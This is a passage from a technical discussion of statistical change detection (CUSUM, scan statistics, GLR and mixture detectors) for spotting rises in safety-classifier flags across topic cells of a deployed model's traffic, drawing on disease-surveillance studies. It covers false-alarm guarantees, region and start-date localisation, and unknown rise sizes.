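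The operator can also add up the 200 CUSUM values. In a normal cell, W is zero or close to it most of the time, so this sum is less noisy than the raw total. On a normal day the sum is roughly 57 nats, with a standard deviation of about 9. Ten affected cells would add about 13 nats a day, enough for an alarm in roughly three days, compared with five for the maximum and eight for the total. Part of that advantage arises because the sum's threshold has to be found by simulation, while the other two detectors use a bound that is stricter than necessary. The sum still seems the better choice when the operator expects a rise in many cells that have little in common.

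The sum S in the proof differs from the sum of CUSUMs because it adds likelihood ratios, which are exponentials of the evidence. One region with 14 nats of evidence therefore outweighs a thousand regions with 5 nats each, so S behaves much like a maximum.

Zhou and Qiu (2026), in *Transparent Sequential Learning and Monitoring of Spatiotemporal Disease Incidence Rates*, subtract the expected rate at each location, remove the correlation with other places and earlier times, and sum the squares of what remains. A CUSUM then accumulates the excess of that sum over its normal value. They set the control limit by resampling blocks of past data, which preserves short-term dependence that the decorrelation may have missed.

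Squaring gives large local deviations more weight. If flags tripled in the five cells, a sum of squares over all 200 cells would rise by about 1.2 standard deviations a day, compared with about 0.7 for the total. If flags rose 10% everywhere, the sum of squares would rise by only about 0.9, compared with about 1.4 for the total. The sum of squares also treats a fall like a rise, so a retrained classifier that stopped flagging harmless biology questions could set off an alarm.

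A combined statistic doesn't identify the affected region, and it can miss a local outbreak. Allévius and Höhle ran Hotelling's T², which reduces the deviations in all the series to one number, on monthly meningococcal cases in Germany's 16 states in 2004 and 2005. It raised no alarm with the limit set to allow one false alarm every three years. Kulldorff's prospective scan, applied to the 413 districts, found an area around Aachen that matched a confirmed cluster. The scan had much finer data and a different alarm limit, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the cluster was only about four districts wide and could easily disappear in state totals.

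An operator need not choose between the total and the regions. The casino proof still works if the gamblers at different tables start with different stakes, as long as the stakes for one day add up to a dollar. If region j gets a share w_j, its threshold is

b_j = ln(ARL / w_j),

and the whole detector still has an ARL of at least the chosen value. Giving half the stake to the total and dividing the other half among 2,000 regions sets the thresholds at 7.6 for the total and 15.2 for each region. Compared with running either detector alone, this delays the detection of a 10% rise everywhere by less than a day and the tripling in the five cells by about a tenth of a day. It seems a very good bargain.

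### Does a p-value fix the false-alarm rate?

Health departments mostly run SaTScan every day or week and act when the p-value is low or the recurrence interval is long, rather than setting thresholds this way. Statisticians have argued for years over what false-alarm rate the departments' method gives.

Woodall, Marshall and colleagues (2008), in *On the use and evaluation of prospective scan methods for health‐related surveillance*, showed that the recurrence interval leaves out important aspects of a detector's performance. Correa, Assunção and Costa (2014), in *A critical look at prospective surveillance using a scan statistic*, concluded that under SaTScan's usual alarm rules the significance level has no relationship to the ARL or the recurrence interval, and that the ARL can be infinite. They "strongly oppose" using the scan with those rules for continuous monitoring.

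What seems to be an early version of that paper, with its simulations, forms a chapter of Correa's thesis. She generated 1,000 series of normal Poisson counts with no regions, and had SaTScan analyse each series 301 times as it grew from 100 counts to 400. An alarm was any p-value of 0.05 or less. The results depended heavily on how the software allowed for earlier analyses:

| Allowance for earlier analyses | Series with at least one false alarm |
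|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| The last 100 analyses | 13% |
| All earlier analyses | 7% |

The allowance for earlier analyses, which Kulldorff proposed in 2001, compares today's highest score with the highest score from a whole run of simulated analyses. Correa then extended the test to 266 series of up to 20,000 counts. With an allowance for all earlier analyses, 62% of the series never produced an alarm, which she took as a sign that the average run length (ARL) might be infinite.

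A short calculation reproduces these figures. When the rule allows for all n analyses so far, its threshold is the level that the highest of n normal scores has a 5% chance of exceeding. The newest score therefore has a probability of only about 0.05/n of starting a false alarm. Multiplying together the probabilities of no alarm at each analysis gives a probability of about n^(−0.05) that none has occurred by analysis n. For 20,000 analyses that is about 60%, close to Correa's 62%, and between lengths 100 and 400 it gives false alarms in 7% of series, as she found. By this calculation an alarm does come eventually, but the ARL is infinite because it is the sum of n^(−0.05) over all n.

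This rule is unsuitable for an operator. The ARL is infinite because the threshold never stops rising, which makes the detector less sensitive the longer it runs. The lifetime risk of a false alarm also exceeds the nominal 5%, since 38% of the long series had one.

Correa and colleagues seem to go too far when the scan allows for a fixed number of past analyses, because the significance level and that number together determine the ARL. At a 5% level, the ARL is roughly 20 times the number of past analyses. With an allowance for the last 100, the chance of a new false alarm stays at about 0.0005 per analysis. That implies an ARL of about 1,950 analyses and false alarms in 14% of the shorter series, compared with the 13% that Correa observed. An operator who scanned daily and allowed for the last 51 analyses would get an ARL of about 1,000 days.

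Correa compared the time of each first alarm with that alarm's recurrence interval and found no relationship under the fixed allowance. But there is little reason to expect a more extreme false alarm to arrive later than a mild one, so her plot doesn't show whether using a minimum recurrence interval as the alarm limit would give the intended average run length (ARL).

In their 2015 reply to the critique, Kulldorff and Kleinman argued, according to Allévius and Höhle, that the simulations showed the expected result in one of the three prospective cases and that the objections to the other two were based on misunderstandings. Correa and colleagues answered that the failure to account for future analyses remained a concern. They are right about the rule that adjusts for all earlier analyses, because its thresholds don't account for later ones.

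The recurrence interval has a simpler meaning than the ARL. If a daily scan signals whenever a valid p-value is 0.001 or less, it will produce an average of one false signal per 1,000 days, no matter how the signals depend on one another. But that average doesn't show how the false signals cluster. One chance run of high counts can keep several overlapping windows above the limit for days.

Correa's unadjusted scans give an idea of how much this matters. At a 5% level the recurrence interval is 20 analyses, so a series of 301 analyses should produce about 15 false signals on average. If signals were independent, only about 1 series in 5 million would have none, but 10% did. If bunches of signals arrive at a steady rate, that 10% implies an ARL of about 130 analyses, more than six times the recurrence interval.

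The Virginia Tech dissertation likewise found that the supposed link between the recurrence interval and the average time to a signal disappears when the monitoring statistic is correlated over time. It proposed reporting the average time between signal events and the average length of an event. These measures are more useful to an operator whose effort goes mostly into investigations, since five consecutive signals about the same region need only one investigation.

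When false alarms bunch together, the average run length (ARL) is longer than the recurrence interval, so the first false alarm comes later on average than the interval implies. Invalid p-values, like those in Neill's pharmacy data, can make false alarms come sooner than the interval implies, and no formula for converting p-values into waiting times can correct for that.

According to Allévius and Höhle, Tango argued in 2016 that both sides were wrong. He considered it unrealistic of Correa and colleagues to assume an indefinite number of future analyses, and he objected to their focus on the ARL because it does not indicate where an outbreak is. He criticised Kulldorff and Kleinman for taking the total number of cases in the study period as given.

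His point about indefinite monitoring has less force for a deployed model, which has no planned end date. An operator may still prefer a guarantee for a fixed period, such as the three months until the next partition of prompts. The casino proof supplies one, because step 4 also shows that

P(false alarm within n days) ≤ M × n / e^b.

With 2,000 regions and a threshold of b = 14.5, the risk of a false alarm over 90 days is at most 9%. The average run length (ARL) ignores location, so a detector that raised prompt alarms but named the wrong topic would score well on both ARL and delay. Evaluating the detector therefore also requires a separate measure of how well it finds the region.

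Tango's objection to fixing the total matters most during a large surge. Suppose flags tripled in every cell for the last 10 days of a 30-day study period. The average over the whole period would rise from 200 flags a day to 333, and the expected count in the five cells would rise from 5 to 8.3. Their 15 flags would then look like an 80% rise instead of a 200% rise. A CUSUM whose baseline comes from earlier data avoids this problem, but it depends on that baseline being right.

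The safest course for an operator who has to state a false-alarm rate is to set a fixed threshold from the M-region bound, or to run the entire detector day by day over simulated or past normal traffic and measure the time to the first alarm. The recurrence interval is still useful for ranking the resulting alarms.

Field results show why a strict limit should not be used alone. *Multistate analysis of prospective Legionnaires’ disease cluster detection using SaTScan, 2011–2015* simulated prospective scans in ten US states and found 39 distinct signals with p-values below 0.05. None matched a cluster that health departments had identified by traditional means, and only seven had p-values below 0.01. Some may have been real clusters that nobody noticed, but a p-value just under 0.05 in a daily scan has a recurrence interval of only 20 days, so many of the signals could be due to chance.

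Yet some confirmed outbreaks have begun with modest signals. *Detection of Acute Hepatitis C Outbreaks in California Using SaTScan* describes two, one of legionellosis and one of salmonellosis, whose initial recurrence intervals were 1.4 and 2.3 years. A limit of 1,000 days, or 2.7 years, would have excluded both first signals. The same article cites a simulation study of legionellosis in which a limit of 100 days balanced speed against the share of signals that were real, though it still missed a small, slowly growing outbreak. At 100 days, a daily scan produces three or four false signals a year on average. That is tolerable if someone only has to read 15 flagged conversations each time, but probably too many if each signal leads to suspending a feature.

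## How far the named region and start date can be trusted

An alarm can name the wrong region even when the detector's false-alarm guarantee is sound. The p-value and the ARL both describe how often the detector would signal if nothing had changed anywhere, so an alarm is evidence that something changed somewhere. Neither is calculated for the case in which some cells changed and others did not. A p-value of 0.001 next to the word "translation" therefore doesn't mean that misuse has almost certainly risen in translation.

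The named region may even be one where nothing changed. Suppose a retrained classifier cuts flags by 85% in half of the 200 cells and leaves the rest alone. The daily total falls from 200 flags to 115. A top-level category of 25 unaffected cells still has 25 flags a day, but Kulldorff's statistic compares shares of the total, so the category's expected count falls to about 14. Over a week the category scores about 27 nats. The alarm correctly signals a change but points to cells that were unaffected. The expectation-based version avoids this particular mistake.

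### Scoring a named region

In a simulation, where the affected cells are known, there are three common ways to score the answer:

- the share of affected cells that the detector found (also called recall or sensitivity);
- the share of named cells that were truly affected (precision);
- the overlap, which is the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in either.

If a detector names four of the five affected cells and two others, it has found 80% of the affected cells, 67% of the cells it named are affected, and the two sets overlap by 57% (four of seven distinct cells). Naming all traffic would score 100% on the first measure, so the first two need to be read together. A few extra cells are acceptable if the operator is going to read the flagged conversations, but not if the operator is about to suspend a feature. If cells differ a lot in size, it's better to calculate these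 percentages from exposure than from the number of cells.

Costa and Kulldorff (2014), in *Maximum linkage space-time permutation scan statistics for disease outbreak detection*, compared the usual cylinder method with two methods that grow irregular regions along links between neighbouring ZIP codes. They replayed a year of influenza visits to emergency departments in and around Boston, one day at a time. On 27 October 2005, the irregular methods identified two ZIP codes over one day, while the cylinder method identified 18 ZIP codes over seven days. Both regions contained two cases against 0.11 expected, so the ratio of observed to expected cases was no basis for choosing between them. The cylinder method's region covered one ZIP code on 30 October and 11 the next day.

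They also added week-long artificial outbreaks in five or six ZIP codes to simulated datasets, 1,000 with a compact outbreak and 1,000 with an irregular one. Even when detection peaked, the methods gave a significant signal in only about half of the datasets. During both kinds of outbreak, cylinders included more unaffected ZIP codes on average than the methods that allow irregular shapes. The most flexible method, which lets the region change shape from day to day, found more of the irregular outbreak but named more wrong ZIP codes just after the outbreak ended. All the methods underestimated how long the outbreaks lasted.

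### Why the edges are less certain than the alarm

The running example shows why the region's boundary is less reliable than the alarm itself. With a list of 2,000 regions, the alarm threshold is 14.5 nats. The five affected cells together add 6.48 nats a day, so they reach the threshold after about 2.2 days. But whether a given cell belongs in the region depends almost entirely on that cell's own flags.

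For a cell that normally has 1 flag a day, the evidence for a tripling after n days with X flags is

X ln 3 − 2n.

If the cell is affected, X averages 3n, and the evidence for keeping it grows by 3 ln 3 − 2, or 1.30 nats a day. If the cell is unaffected, X averages n, and the evidence against adding it grows by 2 − ln 3, or 0.90 nats a day. After 2.2 days, there are 2.9 nats of evidence for keeping an affected cell and 2.0 nats against adding an unaffected one. Each decision about the boundary therefore rests on odds of roughly 18 or 7 to one, compared with about two million to one for the alarm.

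These are averages, and single cells often go the wrong way. Suppose the list of regions allows any combination of the five affected cells and ten unaffected neighbours. The highest-scoring region then consists of exactly those cells whose own evidence is positive, which means at least 4 flags after two days or 6 after three. Taking the start day as known, the chances of error are as follows:

| Days since the rise began | A given affected cell is left out | A given unaffected neighbour is added | All 15 cells are sorted correctly |
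|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| 3 | 12% | 8% | 23% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 67% |
| 14 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 96% |

At a typical alarm, two or three days after the rise begins, the named region is roughly right but almost never exact. After three days it contains, on average, 4.4 of the five affected cells and 0.8 unaffected cells. A week of data removes most of these errors. The operator doesn't need to delay the alarm until then, because the detector can raise it on day 3 with a provisional region and keep revising the region afterwards.

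A shorter list of regions makes the answer look much more certain. In the topic tree, the closest alternatives to the five-cell category are its 25-cell parent and its single cells. Choosing the parent would add 20 unaffected cells and lower the score by 18 nats a day, while choosing a single cell would drop four affected ones and lower it by 5.2. After 2.2 days, the category scores about 40 nats above the parent and 12 above a single cell.

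That certainty depends on the affected cells forming a branch. If three of them belong to one category and two to another, the first category gains only 2.1 nats a day and triggers an alarm after about seven days. The detector then names three affected cells and two unaffected ones, and misses the other two affected cells. It finds 60% of the affected cells, and 60% of the cells it names are affected. The overlap is 43%, or three of the seven cells that are either named or affected. More data won't improve this, because the list of candidate regions doesn't contain a better match. An operator can look for this kind of error by checking the flags in each cell in and around the named region.

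### Selection bias after an alarm

The flags that triggered an alarm also give a distorted picture of the rise because of selection bias. The detector stops when the evidence in one region is unusually high, and it picks that region because its count is the most extreme.

With a threshold of 14.5 nats, an alarm on the first day of a rise requires at least 23 flags in the five cells, which is 4.6 times the normal number. An alarm based on two days requires at least 32 flags (3.2 times normal), and one based on three days requires at least 41 (2.7 times). If flags have actually tripled, an alarm in the first two days therefore overstates the rise. Smaller changes are overstated more. If flags have only doubled, any alarm within three days still shows at least 2.7 times the normal number. A false alarm based on three days also has at least 41 flags, so a high count in the region can't confirm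 the alarm it caused.

Data from after the alarm don't have this problem. Suppose the operator waits one more day and checks whether the five cells have at least 10 flags that day. A region with a real tripling passes this check 93% of the time, and a region where nothing has changed passes it about 3% of the time. The check doesn't work if the campaign has already ended, or if people copy prompts and a burst of duplicates carries over to the next day.

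Another option is to run the detector on a random half of the conversations and use the other half to decide which cells belong in the region. If flag counts follow a Poisson distribution, the two halves are independent, so the reserved half is free of selection bias. But the detector then gains only 3.24 nats a day and takes about 4.5 days instead of 2.2 to reach 14.5 nats. That seems a long delay to accept when fresh data will arrive the next day anyway.

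### A confidence set for the start date

Theorists have studied the start date more than the region. CUSUM gives an estimate of the start date with no extra computation: the day after W was last at zero. A confidence set lists all the days on which the rise could plausibly have begun, with a stated chance of including the true one.

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct such a set after an alarm from any detector, without needing to know how the detector works. They prove that if the detector has a finite ARL, no set of past days can be guaranteed 90% coverage over all alarms. Such a detector sometimes gives an alarm before anything has changed, when the true start is still in the future. Their guarantee therefore covers only alarms that come after the change.

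This restriction matters because an operator doesn't know whether an alarm came before or after the change. In one of their simulations, where the change came at step 500 and the detector was fairly prone to false alarms, the sets contained the true date in 90% of the runs where the alarm followed the change, but in only 55% of all runs. The date is therefore worth interpreting only after fresh data have confirmed the rise.

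The method tests each candidate day t up to the alarm. If the rise really began later than t, the days just after t look too normal. If it began earlier, the days just before t look too high. Each of these gives a likelihood ratio against t, and the set keeps t if the largest ratio stays below

2 / (α × r_t),

where α is the permitted error (0.1 for a 90% set) and r_t is the chance that the detector would still have been silent by day t if nothing had changed. The operator estimates r_t by running the detector on simulated normal data. The threshold rises as r_t falls, so the sets get wider when a change comes late relative to the ARL.

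The simplest form of the method requires independent observations and a known distribution before the change. The distribution after the change can be unknown, as long as it belongs to a class the user specifies. A second version, which uses simulation to set thresholds, needs parametric models of the data but allows observations to depend on one another if the models include that dependence.

Saha and Ramdas tested both versions on noise whose average moved by one standard deviation, with a coverage target of 90%. The general version covered the true date in 94–95% of the 500 runs where the alarm followed the change, and its sets had about 12 points. With simulated thresholds, coverage was 91% and the sets had 9 to 10 points. The average detection delay was about 13 steps, so the uncertainty about the date was nearly as long as the delay. In a separate comparison with the same target, an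 older method by Wu, designed only for CUSUM, covered the true date just 77–84% of the time.

For the five cells, the start date is easier to establish than the region's edges, because every cell in the region contributes evidence about the date. With α at 0.1 and r_t close to 1, ruling out a day takes ln 20, or 3.0 nats, of evidence. On average, there would be 4.5 nats of evidence against a date one day too early and 6.5 against a date one day too late. The method would exclude the day before the true start about 76% of the time and the day after it at least 81% of the time, so the set of remaining dates would usually contain only one or two days. An operator who watched only the daily total would gain about a quarter of a nat for each day the date was off, so the date would be uncertain by about 12 days in each direction.

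This calculation treats the region as known. If the detector chose the region, the test has to allow for a rise in any region on the list, or selection bias returns. The method can do this in principle, since one observation can be the whole day's table of counts, but the sets would be wider.

*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, June 2026) removes the need for any model of the data. It assumes only that observations before the change are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the same is true of those after it. For each candidate date, the method ranks every new observation among those since that date. If the date is right, the ranks are uniformly random. If the change came later, the ranks show a pattern because they cover data from both before and after the change. A similar test running backwards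 in time excludes dates that are too late.

The detector must also meet one of two conditions. Either its probability of ever giving a false alarm is below one, or the timing of its false alarms doesn't depend on what normal data look like. Rank-based detectors meet the second condition, but a CUSUM with Poisson baselines generally doesn't. The appendix gives a different assumption for such cases.

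The published examples are encouraging, though each is a single run. In a stream of handwritten digits that switched from 3s to 7s at observation 400, the 90% set of possible change dates ran from 395 to 400. When 20% of the digits before and after the switch were the other digit, the set ran from 396 to 407. In a stream that switched from white wine to red at observation 400, a one-sided set correctly placed the change no earlier than 387, but it included nearly every later date up to 499.

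Daily flag counts suit this method poorly. In the version Saha and Ramdas tested, each observation can multiply the evidence against a date by at most 1.5, and a two-sided 90% set needs a factor of at least 20. The method therefore can't exclude a date as too early until it has eight observations from that date on, which takes more than a week with daily totals. Ranking individual conversations would supply enough data, but weekly cycles or a changing mix of topics would break exchangeability.

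### Guarantees for the region

Saha and Ramdas leave the case of many simultaneous streams to future work. Other researchers have studied how to identify which streams changed, but their methods have weaker guarantees or are slower than one might hope.

The oldest approach, change detection and isolation, assumes that the user can list every way the system might fail, and it aims to limit both false alarms and wrong diagnoses. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Partially-Observed Sequential Change Detection and Isolation*, trace one branch of it to Nikiforov, who extended Lorden's theory in 1995. In their example, a metal-forming process has five measurements. A temperature fault disturbs four of them and a fault in the holding force disturbs three, so the pattern identifies the fault. An operator could treat each region on the list as one type of fault. This works well for regions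 that differ a lot. When two regions differ by one unaffected cell, the evidence distinguishing them grows by 0.90 nats a day, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about five days. The framework also assumes that exactly one of the listed faults has occurred, which excludes the split category above.

A second approach treats every cell as a separate stream and tries to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of named streams that haven't changed. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, points out that controlling the ARL in each stream roughly limits the number of false alarms in a given period, but not their share of all detections.

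Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that no detector with a finite ARL can keep the share of named streams that are false below 100% in the worst case. If no stream ever changes, a finite ARL means that an alarm will still come eventually, and every stream named in it will be false. A report made at the first alarm is then entirely wrong, even if that alarm takes 10,000 steps on average.

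Their remedy is to divide the error by the expected monitoring time, a measure they call error over patience. If it is at most α, the false discovery rate is at most αB for any reporting rule whose expected duration is at most B days. Their procedure keeps a CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for each of K streams. It names the r highest streams if all of them reach

K / (α × r),

using the largest r for which this is true. Several strong streams therefore lower the bar for one another. The streams may depend on each other, but each statistic must remain valid given the past of all of them, the same condition as in the casino proof for many regions.

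Suppose the operator wants false cells to make up at most 10% of any report within 90 days, on average. With 200 cells, α is 0.1/90, and the threshold is 180,000 (12.1 nats) for a single cell or 36,000 (10.5 nats) for each of five. At 1.30 nats a day, one affected cell needs about nine days to reach its threshold, and five together need about eight. The region alarm came after 2.2 days. Dandapanthula and Ramdas explain why a better method can't simply remove this gap. Many streams can jointly show that something changed, but if the streams are independent, the others carry no information about whether a particular stream is affected.

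The operator could also apply the procedure to overlapping regions instead of cells and name them sooner. But a region counts as changed as soon as any cell in it has changed, so the procedure would guarantee only that most of the named regions contain at least one affected cell, not that their edges are accurate.

Chen, Wang and Samworth (2021), in *Inference in high-dimensional online changepoint detection*, give perhaps the closest equivalent of a confidence set for the region. Their method watches many series for a shift in their averages and, after an alarm, estimates which series shifted. With high probability, the estimate contains no unaffected series, even if the method uses only data up to the alarm. The estimate is also guaranteed to include every series with a large shift, but the proof requires extra observations after the alarm, at least 80 times a bound on the detection delay.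 That multiple comes from the proof, and fewer observations would probably be enough in practice. It still seems right that finding all the affected cells takes longer than avoiding wrong ones, which a cautious method can do immediately.

The theory assumes that observations are independent over time, but it allows the series to depend on one another. It also assumes bell-shaped noise, with an extension to somewhat heavier tails. Flag counts in a small cell are much more skewed than a bell curve, and repeated prompts make observations dependent over time.

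Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably identify which series have very weak shifts. If a detector usually responds within r steps, and each of m ≥ 15 series has either no shift or a shift of at most 1/(8√r) standard deviations, then in the worst case the detector misclassifies at least m/32 series on average. For cells with one flag a day and a delay of three days, this bound applies to rises of up to about 7%. The constants are loose, so much larger rises could also be hard to assign in practice.

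### Named clusters in real outbreaks

Field studies also show that the location in the data may not be the location of the cause. This helps explain why, in *Multistate analysis of prospective Legionnaires’ disease cluster detection using SaTScan, 2011–2015*, none of the 39 signals matched any of the 36 clusters that health departments knew about. The scan could not have found 19 of those clusters. In 14 of them, patients caught the disease while traveling, at a hotel for example, but the data recorded where they lived. The other five lasted longer than the 90-day limit of the search.

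It also missed the remaining 17 clusters. The researchers suggest this may be because so many were small. The median known cluster had two cases. The 39 signals look doubtful too, since a retrospective scan of all five years found nothing significant. But the researchers couldn't investigate the signals, and they don't call them false positives.

A topic partition has the same weakness when the common cause is a shared jailbreak instead of a shared topic.

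The California study of hepatitis C, published in October 2026, is more favourable, although it rests on one outbreak. Two patients had caught the virus at a Los Angeles pain clinic on the same day in August 2022. *Detection of Acute Hepatitis C Outbreaks in California Using SaTScan* reconstructed the data available on 28 August, one day after the second case, and ran a single prospective scan. The scan produced three new clusters, and one matched the outbreak. It contained three patients within about 19 km of its centre, two from the clinic and one with no known link to it. A third clinic patient had moved out of state and was missing from the data. Counting patients instead of cells, the scan found two of the three clinic patients, two of the three patients in the cluster were from the clinic, and the overlap was 50%.

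The signal also depended on the settings. Its recurrence interval was 1.7 years when the researchers grouped cases by week, but 77 days when they grouped them by day, and 32 days when they limited clusters to a radius of 10 km. The last two would have fallen short of the 100 days the study required for an alarm. The researchers already knew about the outbreak when they compared these settings, which nobody would in live monitoring.

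A retrospective scan of two full years of data found the same outbreak, but only two of the five patients in its cluster were from the clinic. The extra data made the cluster less accurate because the clinic patients were infected on a single day, and later weeks could add only unrelated cases. In the running example, waiting makes the region's boundaries more accurate because the affected cells keep producing extra flags. An operator who revises a region after an alarm should therefore first check that the rise is continuing, and keep a record of the region as it was on the day of the alarm.

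## When the new misuse rate is unknown

The CUSUM in the running example is tuned to detect a tripling of flags. In the five cells, each flag adds 1.1 nats and each day subtracts 10, so the sum drifts upward only if flags average more than 9.1 a day, about 1.8 times the normal 5. If flags rise by half, to 7.5 a day, the sum loses 1.8 nats on an average day and keeps returning to zero, so only a chance run of high counts can raise the alarm. With the threshold of 14.5 nats that allows for 2,000 regions, the average wait for an alarm is more than two years, compared with 27 days for a CUSUM tuned to a 50% rise.

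The false-alarm guarantee still holds through all this, because its proof uses only the normal rate. The delay formula b / I also needs the assumed new rate to be the true one. If flags actually average θ a day, a CUSUM tuned to a multiplier of r gains

θ ln r − (r − 1)μ

nats a day, and when that is negative the formula gives no useful limit on the delay. An operator who tests a detector only on normal traffic, and finds few false alarms, could therefore approve one that is nearly blind to moderate rises.

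Guessing too high does far more damage than guessing too low. These are approximate average delays for the five cells when the detector searches 2,000 regions and guarantees an ARL of 1,000 days:

| Flags a day after the change | Tuned to a tripling | Tuned to a 50% rise | Four sizes at once | Size known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | over 2 years | 27 days | 30 days | 27 days |
| 10 | 13 days | 10 days | 9 days | 8 days |
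| 15 | 2.9 days | 4.6 days | 3.1 days | 2.9 days |
| 25 | 1.3 days | 2.4 days | 1.3 days | 1.2 days |

An operator who can run only one CUSUM should therefore tune it to the smallest rise worth investigating. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) gives this as one of two options for choosing the new distribution. The other is to use a specific anomaly that the operator expects.

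### Several sizes at once

The fourth column of the table comes from running four CUSUMs in every region, tuned to multipliers of 1.5, 2, 3 and 5. The casino proof treats each pair of region and size as a separate table, so with K sizes and M regions

ARL ≥ e^b / (K × M).

Running four CUSUMs, each tuned to a different size of rise, adds ln 4, or 1.4 nats, to the threshold, which becomes 15.9. This delays detection by about a fifth of a day for a tripling and less than three days for a 50% rise. The delay is slightly longer when the true size falls between the four, but in the five cells the best of the four CUSUMs always gains at least 91% of the nats that a perfectly tuned one would. Each region needs four simple updates per day. The bank can still miss small rises, since even the CUSUM tuned to a 50% rise drifts downward if flags go up by less than 23%.

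A mixture adds the sizes together instead of waiting for one of them to reach the threshold alone. For each size k the operator keeps the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R_t(k), gives it a fixed weight w_k, and raises an alarm when

w₁R_t(1) + … + w_K R_t(K) ≥ γ.

If the weights sum to one, the ARL is at least γ. With M regions, each with its own mixture, the limit is M × γ. At equal weights, the mixture never raises its alarm later than the bank of CUSUMs, just as summing over regions is never slower than taking the maximum. The mixture again requires K updates. An operator who thinks large surges are more likely than small ones can give large surges more weight. A poor choice of weights slows detection but doesn't affect the false-alarm bound.

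*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves an upper limit on the delay for every size of rise within a stated range. For rises between 50% and fivefold in the five cells, the formula gives a main term of 19.8 nats divided by I, compared with 14.5 for a known size. The difference adds at most about ten days for a 50% rise and less than one day for a tripling. The method requires a finer grid than four sizes, but the number of sizes stays fixed as monitoring continues.

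### Fitting the size to the data

The generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR, doesn't use a list of sizes. For each possible starting day it inserts the multiplier that best fits the data since then, and keeps the highest score:

G_t = max over starting days k of [c ln(c/B) + B − c], where c > B.

Here c is the number of flags in the region since day k, and B is the baseline for the same days. This statistic is the expectation-based scan score for a space-time cylinder, so an operator who runs that scan every evening is already running a GLR.

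At the same threshold, the GLR never responds later than the best-tuned CUSUM, provided it considers the true starting day. But the bound e^b no longer applies, because the gambler now picks the multiplier after seeing the count. If the gambler could choose any multiplier between 1.5 and 5 after seeing a normal day's flags in the five cells, a one-dollar bet would return $2.80 on average instead of $1. With no upper limit on the multiplier, the average return would be infinite. Shin and colleagues note more generally that replacing a mixture with a maximum over sizes does not usually preserve the guarantee.

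The operator can still set the GLR's threshold by simulation. *gridcp* (2026), a Python package with a Poisson GLR detector, illustrates this on photon counts from NASA's Fermi space telescope. Its users simulate Poisson counts at the background rate and choose the threshold that gives a 5% probability of a false alarm. The Poisson detector found a known gamma-ray burst in these data slightly faster than a detector that assumes no particular distribution. A simulated threshold is reliable only if the simulated traffic resembles real traffic, so flags with duplicated prompts would make it unreliable.

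The GLR also can't be updated from yesterday's value alone, because a new day can change the best multiplier for every starting day. Searching only the last w days keeps the work constant, at w scores per region per day for Poisson counts. Wang and Xie require w to be at least ln(ARL) / I for the smallest rise of interest, so that the limited search remains asymptotically optimal. With 2,000 regions, the threshold replaces ln(ARL), and a 50% rise in the five cells needs a window of about 27 days. A 14-day window would collect 7.6 nats on average, about half of what an alarm requires.

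The adaptive CUSUM goes back to fair bets by estimating the multiplier only from earlier days. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, analyse a version that, for Poisson counts, becomes

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + X_t ln r̂ − (r̂ − 1)μ),

where r̂ is the number of flags in the previous w days divided by their baseline. The operator fixes r̂ before today's count arrives, so the proof that ARL ≥ e^b goes through unchanged. The theory also needs a floor under r̂, such as 1.2, so that "no change" is not among the candidate rises.

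Detection takes longer when the detector must learn the new rate. With a window of w days, the detector in the worst case collects no useful evidence for the first w days after the change, then loses roughly 1/(2w) nats a day to estimation error. A longer window extends the initial wait but reduces the daily loss. According to Xie and colleagues, the best length for one unknown parameter is about √(b/2) / I. For a 50% rise and b = 14.5, this is 5 days, and the main terms of their bound then give a delay of about 39 days, compared with 27 when the new rate is known. If the rate triples, a one-day window adds about a day to the delay.

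The best window length depends on the unknown rise, so they also propose running every window from 1 to W days in parallel, which again adds ln W nats to the evidence needed for an alarm. They emphasise that the adaptive method is faster to compute because it needs a much shorter window than the GLR. The difference in speed hardly matters with daily totals, because 2,000 regions and a 27-day window require only 54,000 GLR scores a day. It would matter to an operator who updated every region after each of 100,000 conversations. For daily misuse counts, the mixture seems the better choice, since it keeps the same false-alarm bound without first having to estimate the size of the rise.

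Veeravalli and Banerjee give a reason to consider alternatives to the GLR. They cite a robust test that can be significantly better than a GLR for some sizes of change at moderate false-alarm rates. The test is designed for the least favourable case in a range of possible changes, but it isn't asymptotically optimal for every size.

### Rises that grow or end

All these methods assume that the rate jumps once and stays there. Suppose instead that the daily number of flags in the five cells rises by one each week, as word of a jailbreak spreads. Ignoring chance variation, the CUSUM tuned to a tripling starts to climb only on about day 29 and raises an alarm on day 42, when the daily number of flags has more than doubled. The bank of CUSUMs tuned to four sizes of jump raises an alarm on about day 32. Those tuned to smaller jumps start to climb while the rise is still modest, so covering several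 sizes helps even when the rate rises gradually.

The operator can also model the growth, with a multiplier that depends on how long ago the rise began. The evidence from today's data then depends on the assumed starting day, so the simple recursion for W no longer works and the operator has to score each starting day within a window. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) simulates noise whose average grows exponentially after the change. A windowed GLR that estimated the growth rate by trying 50 evenly spaced values performed nearly as well as a windowed CUSUM given the true rate, but only when the window was long enough. A 12-step window was shorter than the typical detection delay, so it didn't meet the condition for good performance.

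When a surge is brief, the evidence has to reach the threshold before the surge ends. With four sizes of rise and a threshold of 15.9, the CUSUM tuned to a fivefold rise needs 23 flags in one day to reach it, while the one tuned to a 50% rise needs 46. CUSUMs tuned to large rises are therefore most useful for detecting short surges, and those tuned to small rises are most useful for detecting slow growth.

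Astronomers have the same difficulty with gamma-ray bursts, which vary in brightness and length. *Poisson-FOCuS* (2022) compares the bursts that a CUSUM can detect using one multiplier with those it can detect using a grid of multipliers, then presents a method that needs no grid. For every possible start time, the method represents the evidence as a curve over all multipliers of one or more, and it discards curves that can no longer affect the result. Wang and Xie report that for single-parameter models like this one, the computation per update grows only with the logarithm of the time monitored. These methods still can't reliably detect a surge that is both small and short. One day at three times the normal rate supplies 6.5 nats of evidence on average, well below any threshold that allows for 2,000 regions.

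### What makes a bet valid

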